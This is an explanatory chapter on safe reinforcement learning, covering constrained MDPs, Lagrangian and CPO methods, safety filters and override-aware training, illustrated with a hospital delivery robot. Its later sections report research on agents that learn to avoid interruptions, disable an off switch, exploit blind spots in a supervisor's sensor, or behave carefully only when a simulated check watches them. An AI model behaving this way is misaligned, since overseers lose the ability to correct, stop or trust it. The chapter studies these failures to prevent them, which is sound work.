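
### A limit instead of a price

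The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the task is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under the policy π, $J_C(\pi)$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. For the delivery robot, the cost can again be the number of time steps within a metre of a person. With $d = 10$, the robot may spend an average of one second per delivery that close to people.

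Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that safety requirements should normally be expressed as constraints. A designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The break-even penalty for a close pass, for example, depends on the time saved, the risk and the discount factor, but a hospital can set a limit of ten steps without knowing any of these. Safety requirements also tend to have a point beyond which further reductions aren't useful. A limit can mark that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding the robot for going further. A constraint on striking people also stays valid when the robot gets a different job.

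Someone still has to decide that one second is acceptable and two seconds are not. A designer can leave drip stands out of the cost function as easily as out of the reward. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints merely move the specification problem. They reply that separating the "do"s and "don't"s should make both easier to learn, though they call this a conjecture.

### How training finds the price

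Most algorithms for CMDPs turn the limit back into a penalty. They multiply the excess cost by a number λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which is never negative, and try to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[\,J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\,\big].$$

For any fixed λ, this is a reward with a safety term of λ points per unit of cost. The part $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. But λ changes during training according to the rule

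$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where α is a step size. After each batch of runs, the algorithm estimates the cost of the current policy. It raises the penalty if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. Then it trains the policy further with the new penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a penalty of zero, and α is 0.02. Without a penalty, it spends 40 steps per delivery within a metre of people, so the penalty rises to

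$$\lambda_1 = 0+0.02\,(40-10)=0.6.$$

At 0.6 points per step, some wider paths become worthwhile, and the average falls to 25 steps. This is still above the limit:

$$\lambda_2 = 0.6+0.02\,(25-10)=0.9.$$

The higher penalty brings the average down to 6 steps. The robot is now more careful than it has to be, so the penalty falls:

$$\lambda_3 = 0.9+0.02\,(6-10)=0.82.$$

Ideally, the penalty settles at a value that keeps the average at ten steps. If the owner later doubles every reward, further training should double the penalty too, and nobody has to change the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, however, the penalty grows without end, and the reward eventually has little effect on training.

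In practice, the penalty and the cost often swing up and down instead of settling. The multiplier adds up the excess from all earlier rounds, so it can stay high long after the policy has become cautious. Some versions therefore use a PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering, which also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the classical and PID versions still oscillate and frequently violate their limits, and that a different controller reduced violations by 74% in the best case.

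### Constrained Policy Optimization

The multiplier method aims for compliance at the end of training and promises nothing about the policies along the way. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to comply, at least approximately. Their algorithm, CPO, calculates the penalty from scratch at each update, so it carries over no excess from earlier rounds. In each update, the algorithm

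1. runs the current policy and collects a batch of data;
2. estimates how small changes to the network's weights would affect the reward and the cost;
3. looks among the policies close to the current one for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit;
4. if no nearby policy complies, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the cost;
5. shortens the step if the data suggest that the new policy would break the limit.

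"Close" means the two policies choose actions with similar probabilities. The allowed difference, δ, defines a *trust region*, within which the estimates are reasonably accurate.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an exact update of this kind can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, from any state, if the new policy chooses the next action and the old policy acts from then on. For δ = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.07. The practical algorithm also only approximates the exact update. Achiam and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin, which they create by adding to the cost the predicted probability of soon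 entering an unsafe state.

In one simulation used to test CPO, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1 for leaving that area, it earned the reward but spent far more time outside than allowed. With a penalty of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward. CPO kept the time outside near the limit. The multiplier method did too until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and its time outside rose sharply before the penalty had grown enough to prevent it. In simpler tasks, the researchers tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

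### Problems that no fixed weighting solves

The owner who accepts a close pass on one delivery in ten cannot reliably get this behaviour from a fixed penalty. A constraint can express this limit, but the multiplier method still trains the robot with one penalty at a time. As the penalty moves back and forth across the break-even value of 200, the policy switches between always passing close and never passing close. The rate of close passes averaged over many updates can meet the limit even though no individual policy behaves as the owner wanted.

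Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that even very simple tasks can have this problem. In a hospital version of their example, a robot patrols an east wing and a west wing, with a hub between them. From the hub, it has to go to one of the wings. From a wing, it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each wing, and should spend as much of the rest as possible at the hub.

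The solution is for the robot to toss a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options. It then spends a third of its time in each place.

Now suppose the designer replaces the two requirements with weights. The robot earns 1 point for each step at the hub, $\lambda_E$ points in the east wing and $\lambda_W$ in the west wing.

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the hub as often as possible and spends half its time there, so the wings get too little.
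- If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy is to stay in that wing forever.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns one point per step, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the right one.

The theory behind the multiplier method is correct even here. For the right weights, the highest weighted reward equals the highest reward that a compliant policy can earn, and the compliant policy achieves it. But non-compliant policies achieve it too. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy may therefore get a robot that never leaves the east wing.

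One remedy is to store the policies from many updates and have the robot draw on all of them, but storing thousands of neural networks is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a single network that takes the weights as an additional input, and keep adjusting the weights while the robot works. The weight for a wing rises while the robot neglects it and falls when the robot has spent more than the required time there. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1 and the reward comes close to the best possible. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met the requirements. Other researchers are trying to make the last policy in training converge, for example in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained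 MDPs* (2026).

Adjusting the weights during operation works better for limits on patrol times than for limits on harm to people. A delivery robot that works through the night in empty corridors has no close passes, so its penalty for closeness falls towards zero. When people arrive in the morning, the penalty has little effect until enough close passes have raised it again. The robot's average may be within the limit, but it passes the first people it meets more closely than the rest.

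### The best policy and the trained policy

The best policy of a CMDP keeps to the limit by definition, but training only approximates that policy, and researchers use benchmarks to measure how closely. The first widely used benchmark was OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. Ray and colleagues trained agents on its 18 constrained tasks with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run.

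Ray and colleagues compared each method with unconstrained PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the costs. On average, CPO exceeded the cost limit by 59% as much as unconstrained PPO. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it by only 3% as much, but earned only 24% as much reward. This ranking contradicted the 2017 results, and they attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors in harder environments. They had also left out the predicted-danger term that served as CPO's safety margin, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings might not give the best performance for any method.

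The four-legged robot had the most trouble. PPO with a multiplier earned essentially no reward on it, although the robot learned to walk well without the constraint. It met the limit largely by not doing its task, like the robot that stays at its charging station.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark and reported each method's cost as a multiple of the limit. The table summarises its results for 20 navigation tasks. TRPO is another standard learning algorithm.

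| Method | Tasks with average cost above the limit | Highest average cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 20 | 33.1 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 6 | 2.6 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 11 | 2.9 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 12 | 2.8 |
| CPO | 12 | 4.0 |

All four constrained methods greatly reduced the cost, and some of the violations are small enough to be noise. But even the most compliant method exceeded the cost limit in nearly a third of the tasks. Ji and colleagues report that the PID controller produced fewer strongly unsafe runs during training, but it exceeded the limit at the end in more tasks than the plain multiplier did. In a task where a small racing car had to press buttons, all eight constrained methods in the study exceeded the limit and earned almost no reward. CPO did better in six simpler tasks that mainly required a robot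 to stay below a speed limit, meeting the cost limit in all of them.

Later work on the same benchmark still reports violations. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two established methods, PCPO and IPO, earned more reward than the paper's own method but found no policy that stayed within a limit of 25. The paper's method kept closer to the limit than its competitors, but with the chosen settings it also broke it frequently.

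A proof about the optimal policy guarantees little about the network that an engineer installs. This includes the theorem about sufficiently large penalties, which assumes an optimal policy. The engineer has to measure whether the trained policy stays within the safety limit and reject it if it doesn't.

### Harm while the agent is learning

Measuring the final policy does not show how much harm the robot did during learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommended also reporting the average cost over all of training. By that measure, PPO with a multiplier had about a quarter as many unsafe steps in Safety Gym as unconstrained PPO.

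The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so even if the average run had met the limit throughout, it could have included 250,000 unsafe steps. In simulation, these steps use only computing time, but a real robot taking ten steps a second would spend almost seven hours in unsafe situations before its training was finished.

CPO aims to satisfy the safety constraint throughout training, but its theory assumes that the initial policy already satisfies it. An untrained robot that drives at random through a busy corridor doesn't meet that assumption. Ray and colleagues also see a basic obstacle for methods that neither use a model nor store past experience, because "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". This obstacle applies equally when the method uses a fixed penalty.

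By contrast, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that, in Safety-Gymnasium experiments, even approximate run-time filters can greatly reduce violations during training.

### Events too rare to learn from

When the cost counts collisions, their rarity makes it difficult to estimate the figure that the multiplier depends on.

Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 deliveries, and the algorithm updates the penalty after every 1,000. A policy that is five times too dangerous has a 61% chance of completing the batch without a collision. The policy then looks safer than necessary, so the algorithm lowers the penalty. If one collision happens, the policy appears to be ten times too dangerous. These errors average out over many batches, but most batches contain no information about which behaviour leads to collisions.

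The predicted-danger term in CPO helps with this by spreading a rare cost over the states that come before it. In simulations by Achiam and colleagues, the term generally improved compliance with the true limit. But the predictor learns from the same experience as the policy, so if nobody fell in front of the robot during training, neither has learned how to handle it.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about such events. With 25 unsafe steps allowed in each run, danger is an everyday experience for the agent.

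### Bad runs behind a good average

When only the average cost is limited, the cost can vary widely between individual runs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO with a multiplier on driving a simulated car to a target. The researchers trained it from three random starting points, for one and for two million steps, and evaluated each of the six resulting policies in 200 runs. The cost was within the limit in 79% of runs but more than four times the limit in 13%.

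These 13% of runs alone accounted for more than half of the average cost the limit allows. If the other runs had had almost no cost, the policy could have met the constraint and still produced a very bad run about one time in eight. Adding signals from a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, produced no detectable improvement on this task.

One way to control individual runs is to include the remaining allowance in the state. The delivery robot could then behave differently after using eight of its ten steps close to people than it would with all ten left. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, by Sootla and colleagues, which gives an infinite penalty once the allowance is used up. The best policy therefore stays within the allowance in practically every run, if any policy can.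 The 2026 paper replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to prove limits on both the lost reward and the total violation.

Another way is to set the limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, an average of zero means that practically every run is free of cost. But the cost is then never below the limit, so a multiplier can only rise, and the growing penalty may again leave the robot at its charging station. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tested several methods with a limit of zero on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks. To qualify for the best reward in a task, a method needed a safety probability of at least 50%. That threshold is reasonable for comparing research methods, but it is far below what a hospital would require of a robot.

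### When the building changes

The average also depends on where the robot works. Suppose 20% of its deliveries during training go through crowded corridors and the rest go through quiet ones. It spends 30 steps close to people on each crowded delivery and 5 on each quiet one. The average is ten steps, so the policy meets the limit. The hospital then moves the robot to a busier building, where 60% of deliveries go through a crowd. The average rises to 20 steps, twice the limit, even though the robot behaves as it did before.

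Here the policy still works as intended in each corridor. Situations that the robot did not encounter in training can cause worse failures, and Krasowski notes that methods based on rewards or constraints guarantee nothing in those situations.

The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues offers some protection against a busier building. If the robot keeps adjusting its penalty while it operates, the extra close passes raise the penalty until the average falls back to ten steps. This requires sensors that can detect close passes and a policy that still reacts sensibly to a higher penalty. The method also responds only after the robot has exceeded the limit, so it is unsuitable for preventing collisions.

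### Hazards that nobody can write as a rule

The main argument for accepting these gaps is that penalties and constraints can deal with harms for which no supervisor has a usable model. A cost function only has to detect harm after it happens, which is often much easier than predicting it, as a supervisor must.

A robot may startle a patient by coming round a corner too quietly or approaching from behind. Engineers would find it very hard to specify the distances, speeds and angles at which this happens, but a nurse watching a video of the robot can usually tell whether a patient flinched. A network trained on such judgements could supply the cost, and the hospital could set a limit of, say, one startled patient per hundred deliveries. The robot would then learn which ways of driving startle patients. Ray and colleagues point out that, in general, techniques for learning rewards from human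 judgements also work for costs.

This approach can also make a robot safer in situations that a supervisor's rule handles poorly. A braking rule based on distance treats a patient who has not seen the robot the same way as a nurse who has. If the robot's sensors can tell them apart, training can teach it to give the patient more room.

"No model", however, often means only that the learning algorithm contains no model. Most agents train in a simulator, which is itself a model of the robot and the people around it. Errors in the simulator pass into the policy, just as errors in a supervisor's model pass into its decisions, but there is no proof to show which errors matter. If simulated patients never flinch, the robot can't learn to avoid startling them. A robot that trains among real people avoids this problem, but it will startle some of them while it learns. A hospital might accept startled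 patients during a trial period, but it could not accept collisions.

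## How an agent learns when its actions are overridden

The supervisor's proof also covers an untrained policy, so a hospital that cannot accept collisions can keep the supervisor on while the robot learns. But overrides also affect what the robot learns, because when the supervisor replaces the robot's proposed action with another, the reward depends on the action executed.

### Four records of one encounter

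In the earlier example from the coarse model of the corridor, the robot is moving at speed 2, six cells from the walker. The policy selects acceleration, but the supervisor makes the robot hold its speed. The walker steps forward, the gap shrinks to three cells, and the robot receives a time penalty of 0.1 points.

A learning algorithm learns from records of such steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the supervisor overrides an action, the designer must decide which action to record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. The table shows what each would record here, with an intervention penalty of half a point.

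| Type of record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | accelerate | −0.1 |
| Proposed action with intervention penalty | accelerate | −0.6 |
| Executed action | hold speed | −0.1 |
| Both (two records) | accelerate / hold speed | −0.6 / −0.1 |

If the record contains the proposed action, the robot learns that accelerating leaves it at speed 2. This is correct for a robot whose supervisor is always there, although it misdescribes what the motors do. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes such an agent as operating in a safe environment protected by the filter, not in the true, unsafe one.

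If the record contains the executed action, the robot can learn that action's actual effects, but not every algorithm can use such records. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that their own policy did not choose, while *on-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the data come from the current policy. In the example, the policy again proposes accelerating with a probability of 60% and holding speed with 30%. The supervisor replaces every acceleration with holding speed, which then makes up 90% of the records, three times its share under the policy. If these runs go worse than usual, the algorithm makes holding speed less likely and accelerating more likely, although the robot never accelerated.

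Krasowski and colleagues recommend learning from the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. Where possible, they prefer learning from the proposed action with a penalty, which also performed best in their tests. If the supervisor masks unsafe actions in a list, the designer does not have to choose between the two, because the policy can only propose actions that the supervisor will execute.

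The type of override also determines which actions the robot gains experience with. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the permitted range, so the robot takes actions there disproportionately often. A failsafe controller makes it brake often, while random replacement spreads its experience across all the safe actions.

### Commands that the agent cannot tell apart

When commands are continuous, a filter can replace different commands with the same one. At six metres and full speed, the barrier filter described earlier requires the robot to brake at 0.38 m/s² or harder. Whether the policy proposes braking more gently, holding its speed or accelerating at 1 m/s², the filter executes −0.38 m/s², so the robot ends up in the same state with the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

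Algorithms for continuous commands often train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the Q-value of each command. They then shift the policy's command in the direction that raises the estimate. A perfect critic gives the same estimate for all the commands that the filter corrects to −0.38, so it provides no direction among them. Even if the best command is to brake at 0.6 m/s², a policy that proposes holding speed gets no signal to brake.

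If the robot can also steer, the filter hides only the differences between commands that are perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, so the robot can still learn to steer better while its proposed speeds remain too high. A supervisor that switches to a fallback controller hides all differences between rejected commands, because they all lead to the same fallback.

An *intervention penalty* can restore the missing direction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared correction from the reward, which for a single command gives

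$$r' = r - \alpha\,(u-\tilde u)^2.$$

Here $u$ is the proposed command, $\tilde u$ the executed one and α the weight of the penalty. With α = 1, accelerating at 1 m/s² loses 1.90 points and holding speed loses 0.14, so the policy can now learn that holding speed is the smaller mistake and that braking is better still. A fixed deduction for each intervention would only separate safe commands from unsafe ones, and all unsafe commands would still receive the same reward.

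Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalise corrections instead of violations because a correction reveals an unsafe proposed action before it causes harm, and the size of the correction indicates how unsafe the action was. If the override works, there may also be no violations to penalise.

In theory, this penalty also avoids the trade-off that a closeness penalty creates. Instead of proposing an unsafe command, the robot could propose the corrected command itself and earn the same reward without the deduction. The best policy under the supervisor therefore never triggers the penalty, and loses no reward by avoiding it. In practice, α affects the trained behaviour, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that training may still produce a policy that sometimes proposes unsafe actions. A policy that explores at random will also occasionally cross the boundary by accident. A high penalty can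 then teach it to stay well away from the boundary, even if the best route runs close to it.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

Engineers can place a projection filter in the environment or in the policy. If the filter is in the environment, the algorithm learns from the proposed commands and treats any change the filter makes to them as part of how the environment responds. If the filter is in the policy, it is the last layer of the network, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed command would change the executed command.

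The slope that tells the policy how to change its command $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial Q(s,u)}{\partial u}\ \text{ in the environment, and }\quad \frac{\partial \tilde u}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial Q(s,\tilde u)}{\partial \tilde u}\ \text{ in the policy.}$$

When the filter is part of the policy, the critic only has to evaluate safe commands, and its estimates differ between them. But every proposal above −0.38 is executed as −0.38, so the factor $\partial \tilde u/\partial u$ is zero and the policy gets no gradient, whatever the critic has learned. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic's slope with respect to these proposals is zero only if the critic is perfect. Real critics have errors, which can leave enough slope to learn from.

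Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal values, assuming that the safe commands form a convex set. Any difference in results therefore comes from learning. The learning is also identical for algorithms such as A2C, whose policy samples its commands at random and whose critic evaluates states instead of commands.

The arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy computes a single command for each state. Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 in four simulations: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering past obstacles and managing a building's energy use. The filter in the environment did clearly better than the filter in the policy in three of them, and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several training runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

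A penalty in the reward cannot fix a filter that is part of the policy, because the zero factor remains. An established remedy is to add the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe range but no further, and it ignores the later consequences of an action. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future intervention penalties from the proposed command, which can move the policy into the interior of the safe range.

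Both remedies improved TD3 in all four tasks. The second critic did better in three, and the direct term did better in the fourth, steering past obstacles, where the best route runs along the edge of the safe range. With the better remedy, a filter in the policy matched or outperformed a filter in the environment with a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, which an engineer would have to find first. On the pendulum, too high a weight made a filter in the environment perform much worse.

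These results support starting with a filter in the environment and adding a penalty if the designer can tune it. A filter in the policy is worth the extra computation mainly for algorithms like TD3, and only with one of the remedies.

### Dependence on the override

An agent shows *dependence* if it needs the override to behave safely or do its task. For example, one policy for the delivery robot might slow down for people by itself, while another drives at full speed everywhere and leaves the braking to the supervisor. With the supervisor on, neither hits anyone, and the reckless policy may even deliver slightly faster. If the algorithm records proposed actions without a penalty, training does not favor the careful policy.

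A collision penalty doesn't change this, because the supervisor prevents the collisions and the robot never loses the points, whether the deduction is 200 or 400,000. Recording the executed action lets the robot learn what happens when it brakes, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. With a mask, the policy similarly gets no evidence against the forbidden actions during training, because it never tries them.

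The robot can also come to depend on the supervisor to complete its task. Suppose a nurse usually waits at the ward door to take the parcel. The supervisor stops the robot in front of her, so the robot never has to learn to stop at the door itself, and it drives past on a day when nobody is waiting.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may grow dependent on its filter, but they don't consider this a problem if the filter stays in operation. In that case, they see good reason to train with the filter on, because a policy trained without one may keep pushing against the limits once engineers add it, making the machine move jerkily.

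Dependence on the override matters if the override can fail. In the earlier example, the robot and an independent supervisor failed together only about once in a million hours. But a robot that drives at everyone in its way is always unsafe, so people are at risk whenever the supervisor fails, about once in a thousand hours.

Whether the robot has learned to brake by itself also matters if someone removes the override. Staff may switch off a supervisor that raises too many false alarms, or the manufacturer may copy the policy to a cheaper robot without the distance sensor. The override may also not cover some hazards. A supervisor that recognises only people does not brake for a drip stand, and a robot that relies on the supervisor for all its braking won't brake either.

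An intervention penalty gives the robot an incentive to brake by itself. Engineers can check whether it has learned to do so by testing the policy in simulation with the supervisor switched off.

### When interruptions bias learning

An agent may learn to avoid the override instead of relying on it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box inside and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. Going out for a box therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The owner considers the boxes outside more important and did not intend the interruptions to change the robot's priorities. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do so.

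Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. While it lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy $\pi_{\text{INT}}$, such as stopping all motion. The executed policy is

$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(a\mid s)=\theta_t\, I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption and $\theta_t$ the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy π approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

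Whether an agent has this property depends on how it values the next state. After each step, Q-learning and a related algorithm called Sarsa move their estimate for the last action towards one of these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{exec}}).$$

Q-learning values the next state $s'$ by the best action available there, even if the supervisor then interrupts the agent. Sarsa uses the action $a_{\text{exec}}$ that the agent executes next, so a forced stop lowers the value of the states and actions that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Safe Sarsa, a slightly modified version, fixes this by drawing the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, whatever the supervisor made the agent do.

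An agent should sometimes take interruptions into account. If the hospital shuts the robot down every night at two o'clock, the robot should accept the shutdown but avoid starting a long delivery at five to two. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

### Ignoring, avoiding and exploiting an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other overrides and learning rules. It introduced the *modified-action Markov decision process*, which adds a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ to the ordinary model. This function gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. It can describe a mask, a fallback controller or a worn motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor that inspects how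 the agent would behave in other states.

They tested the learning rules on a small task with such a supervisor. In hospital terms, the robot chooses between an exercise in a simulator and a real delivery on a ward. In either case it can drive carefully or speed, and a flaw in the reward gives it an extra point for speeding.

| | Careful | Speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0 | 1 |
| Ward | 2 | 3 |

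Whenever the robot is on the ward, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulator. If the robot speeds in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the delivery, and the robot loses three points. In one run out of ten, the environment sends the robot to the place it did not choose, so it gains experience of both places.

The next table shows the trained policies and the reward each earns when it gets the place it chose. For each rule, all 100 training runs led to the same behaviour. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the same target as Safe Sarsa.

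| Learning rule | Chosen place | In the simulator | On the ward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | ward | speeds | tries to speed | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | ward | speeds | tries to speed | −3 |
| Sarsa | simulator | speeds | tries to speed | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | ward | careful | speeds | 3 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the override. While the robot is still exploring, it sometimes drives carefully in the simulated check and then speeds on the ward, so it learns that speeding there earns three points. When the supervisor aborts a delivery, the algorithm records aborting as the executed action, so it assigns the loss to aborting and not to speeding. The robot keeps choosing the ward, and the supervisor stops it every time.

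**Sarsa** learns to avoid the override. It estimates the ward's value from the action the robot executes there, which is aborting, so it chooses the simulator, where nobody intervenes. But it still tries to speed if the environment sends it to the ward.

**The evolution strategy** learns to exploit the check. It tries many variants of a policy and favours those that collect more reward in total, whatever the reason. The variant that collects the most deceives the supervisor by driving carefully in the simulator and speeding on the ward. This earns three points per delivery, whereas careful driving in both places would earn two.

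Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, although they earn the least reward. Agents using these algorithms repeatedly try to speed, which shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed, whereas the flaw stays hidden with the evolution strategy.

In a second task, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left it alone, though individual Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated. The ranking reversed in a third task, where the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment often replaced its moves with random ones. Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it. Similarly, a delivery robot that ignores every change to its actions would not learn to slow down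 on a wet floor.

The designer can influence this by choosing which action to record. The results for Q-learning assume that the record contains the executed action. If it contains the proposed action instead, the algorithm treats the override as part of the environment and learns to take it into account. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only for overrides that respond to what the policy does in the current state, which excludes the check in the simulator.

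This creates a conflict between the two aims of training. For the robot to learn not to depend on the supervisor, interventions have to reduce its reward, and a penalty ensures that they do. But the robot can avoid the penalty either by braking earlier or by taking a route where the supervisor is less likely to intervene, for example because a row of linen carts hides people from the sensor. An imperfect detector gives the robot more blind spots to find.

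An agent that ignores the override has no such incentive, but *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that ignoring a known override is generally suboptimal, so the agent usually gives up reward. The more directly an algorithm maximises the reward it actually receives, the less a designer can count on it to ignore overrides.

### The conditions behind these results

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. Langlois and Everitt also assume finitely many states and actions. The algorithms in both papers store a separate value for each state-action pair, so the proofs do not cover neural networks. Langlois and Everitt's proof that Sarsa converges under an override also requires that a stable solution exists, and they construct a case in which none does.

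The most restrictive condition is that the agent must explore enough to execute every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail on purpose, and make these failures rarer over time. In one of their schedules, the chance that an interruption fails is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the state. If the chance is exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the state always calls for an interruption, about 200 of the first 10,000 interruptions fail.

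Letting a dangerous action through does no harm in a simulator, but in a real corridor the robot might hit someone on many of those occasions. A supervisor with a hard guarantee never lets the action through, so Q-learning that records executed actions never updates that action's value. Whether the robot keeps proposing it then depends on the initial value the designer used to fill the table before training.

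## Experiments that compare penalties, overrides and both

An agent trained under an override may come to depend on it, or it may learn to behave safely without it. To find out which happens, researchers have to train agents with a penalty, with an override, with both and with neither, then test each with the override on and off. Hamilton and colleagues did this on a large scale.

### 880 agents

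Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in 88 configurations, each combining a task, a learning algorithm, a type of override and a way of training. They trained ten agents per configuration, 880 in all. The ten differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. After training, each agent completed 100 test runs with the override and 100 without it.

In one task, the agent had to balance a pendulum. In the other two, it had to dock one spacecraft with another, in two dimensions in one task and three in the other. The craft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. On the way it had to obey a speed limit that fell as it got closer, much like the delivery robot's limit near a person, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Each time step above this limit counted as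 a violation, so the violations were not collisions.

An agent gained one point for docking and lost one for arriving too fast, drifting away or running out of time. It also received a small reward for getting closer. The safety term deducted at least 0.1 points for each step the agent spent above the speed limit.

The table shows the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a switching override that used a formula for the safe set. Each value is an average over 1,000 runs.

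| Training | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Interventions per run, override on | Violations per run, override off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| Penalty | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Override | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Override and penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The penalty alone reduced violations by 99%. Training under the override alone did not reduce them. When the researchers switched the override off, these agents still docked in 83% of runs, but they broke the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps.

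Obeying the limit made runs longer. With the override off, agents trained with the penalty averaged 759 steps per run, compared with 261 for agents trained without any safety measure.

### When a penalty does not prevent dependence

Hamilton and colleagues repeated the docking experiments with three other overrides. One switched to a fallback controller, but checked for danger by simulating the fallback instead of using a formula. The other two made the smallest correction that kept the craft safe. The next table again covers two-dimensional docking with PPO. Its last column gives the violations committed by agents trained with both an override and a penalty, after the researchers switched the override off.

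| Override in training | Docked without penalty, on → off | Docked with penalty, on → off | Violations per run with penalty, off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, formula | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 1.2 |
| Switching, simulation | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 148 |
| Smallest correction, formula | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 153 |
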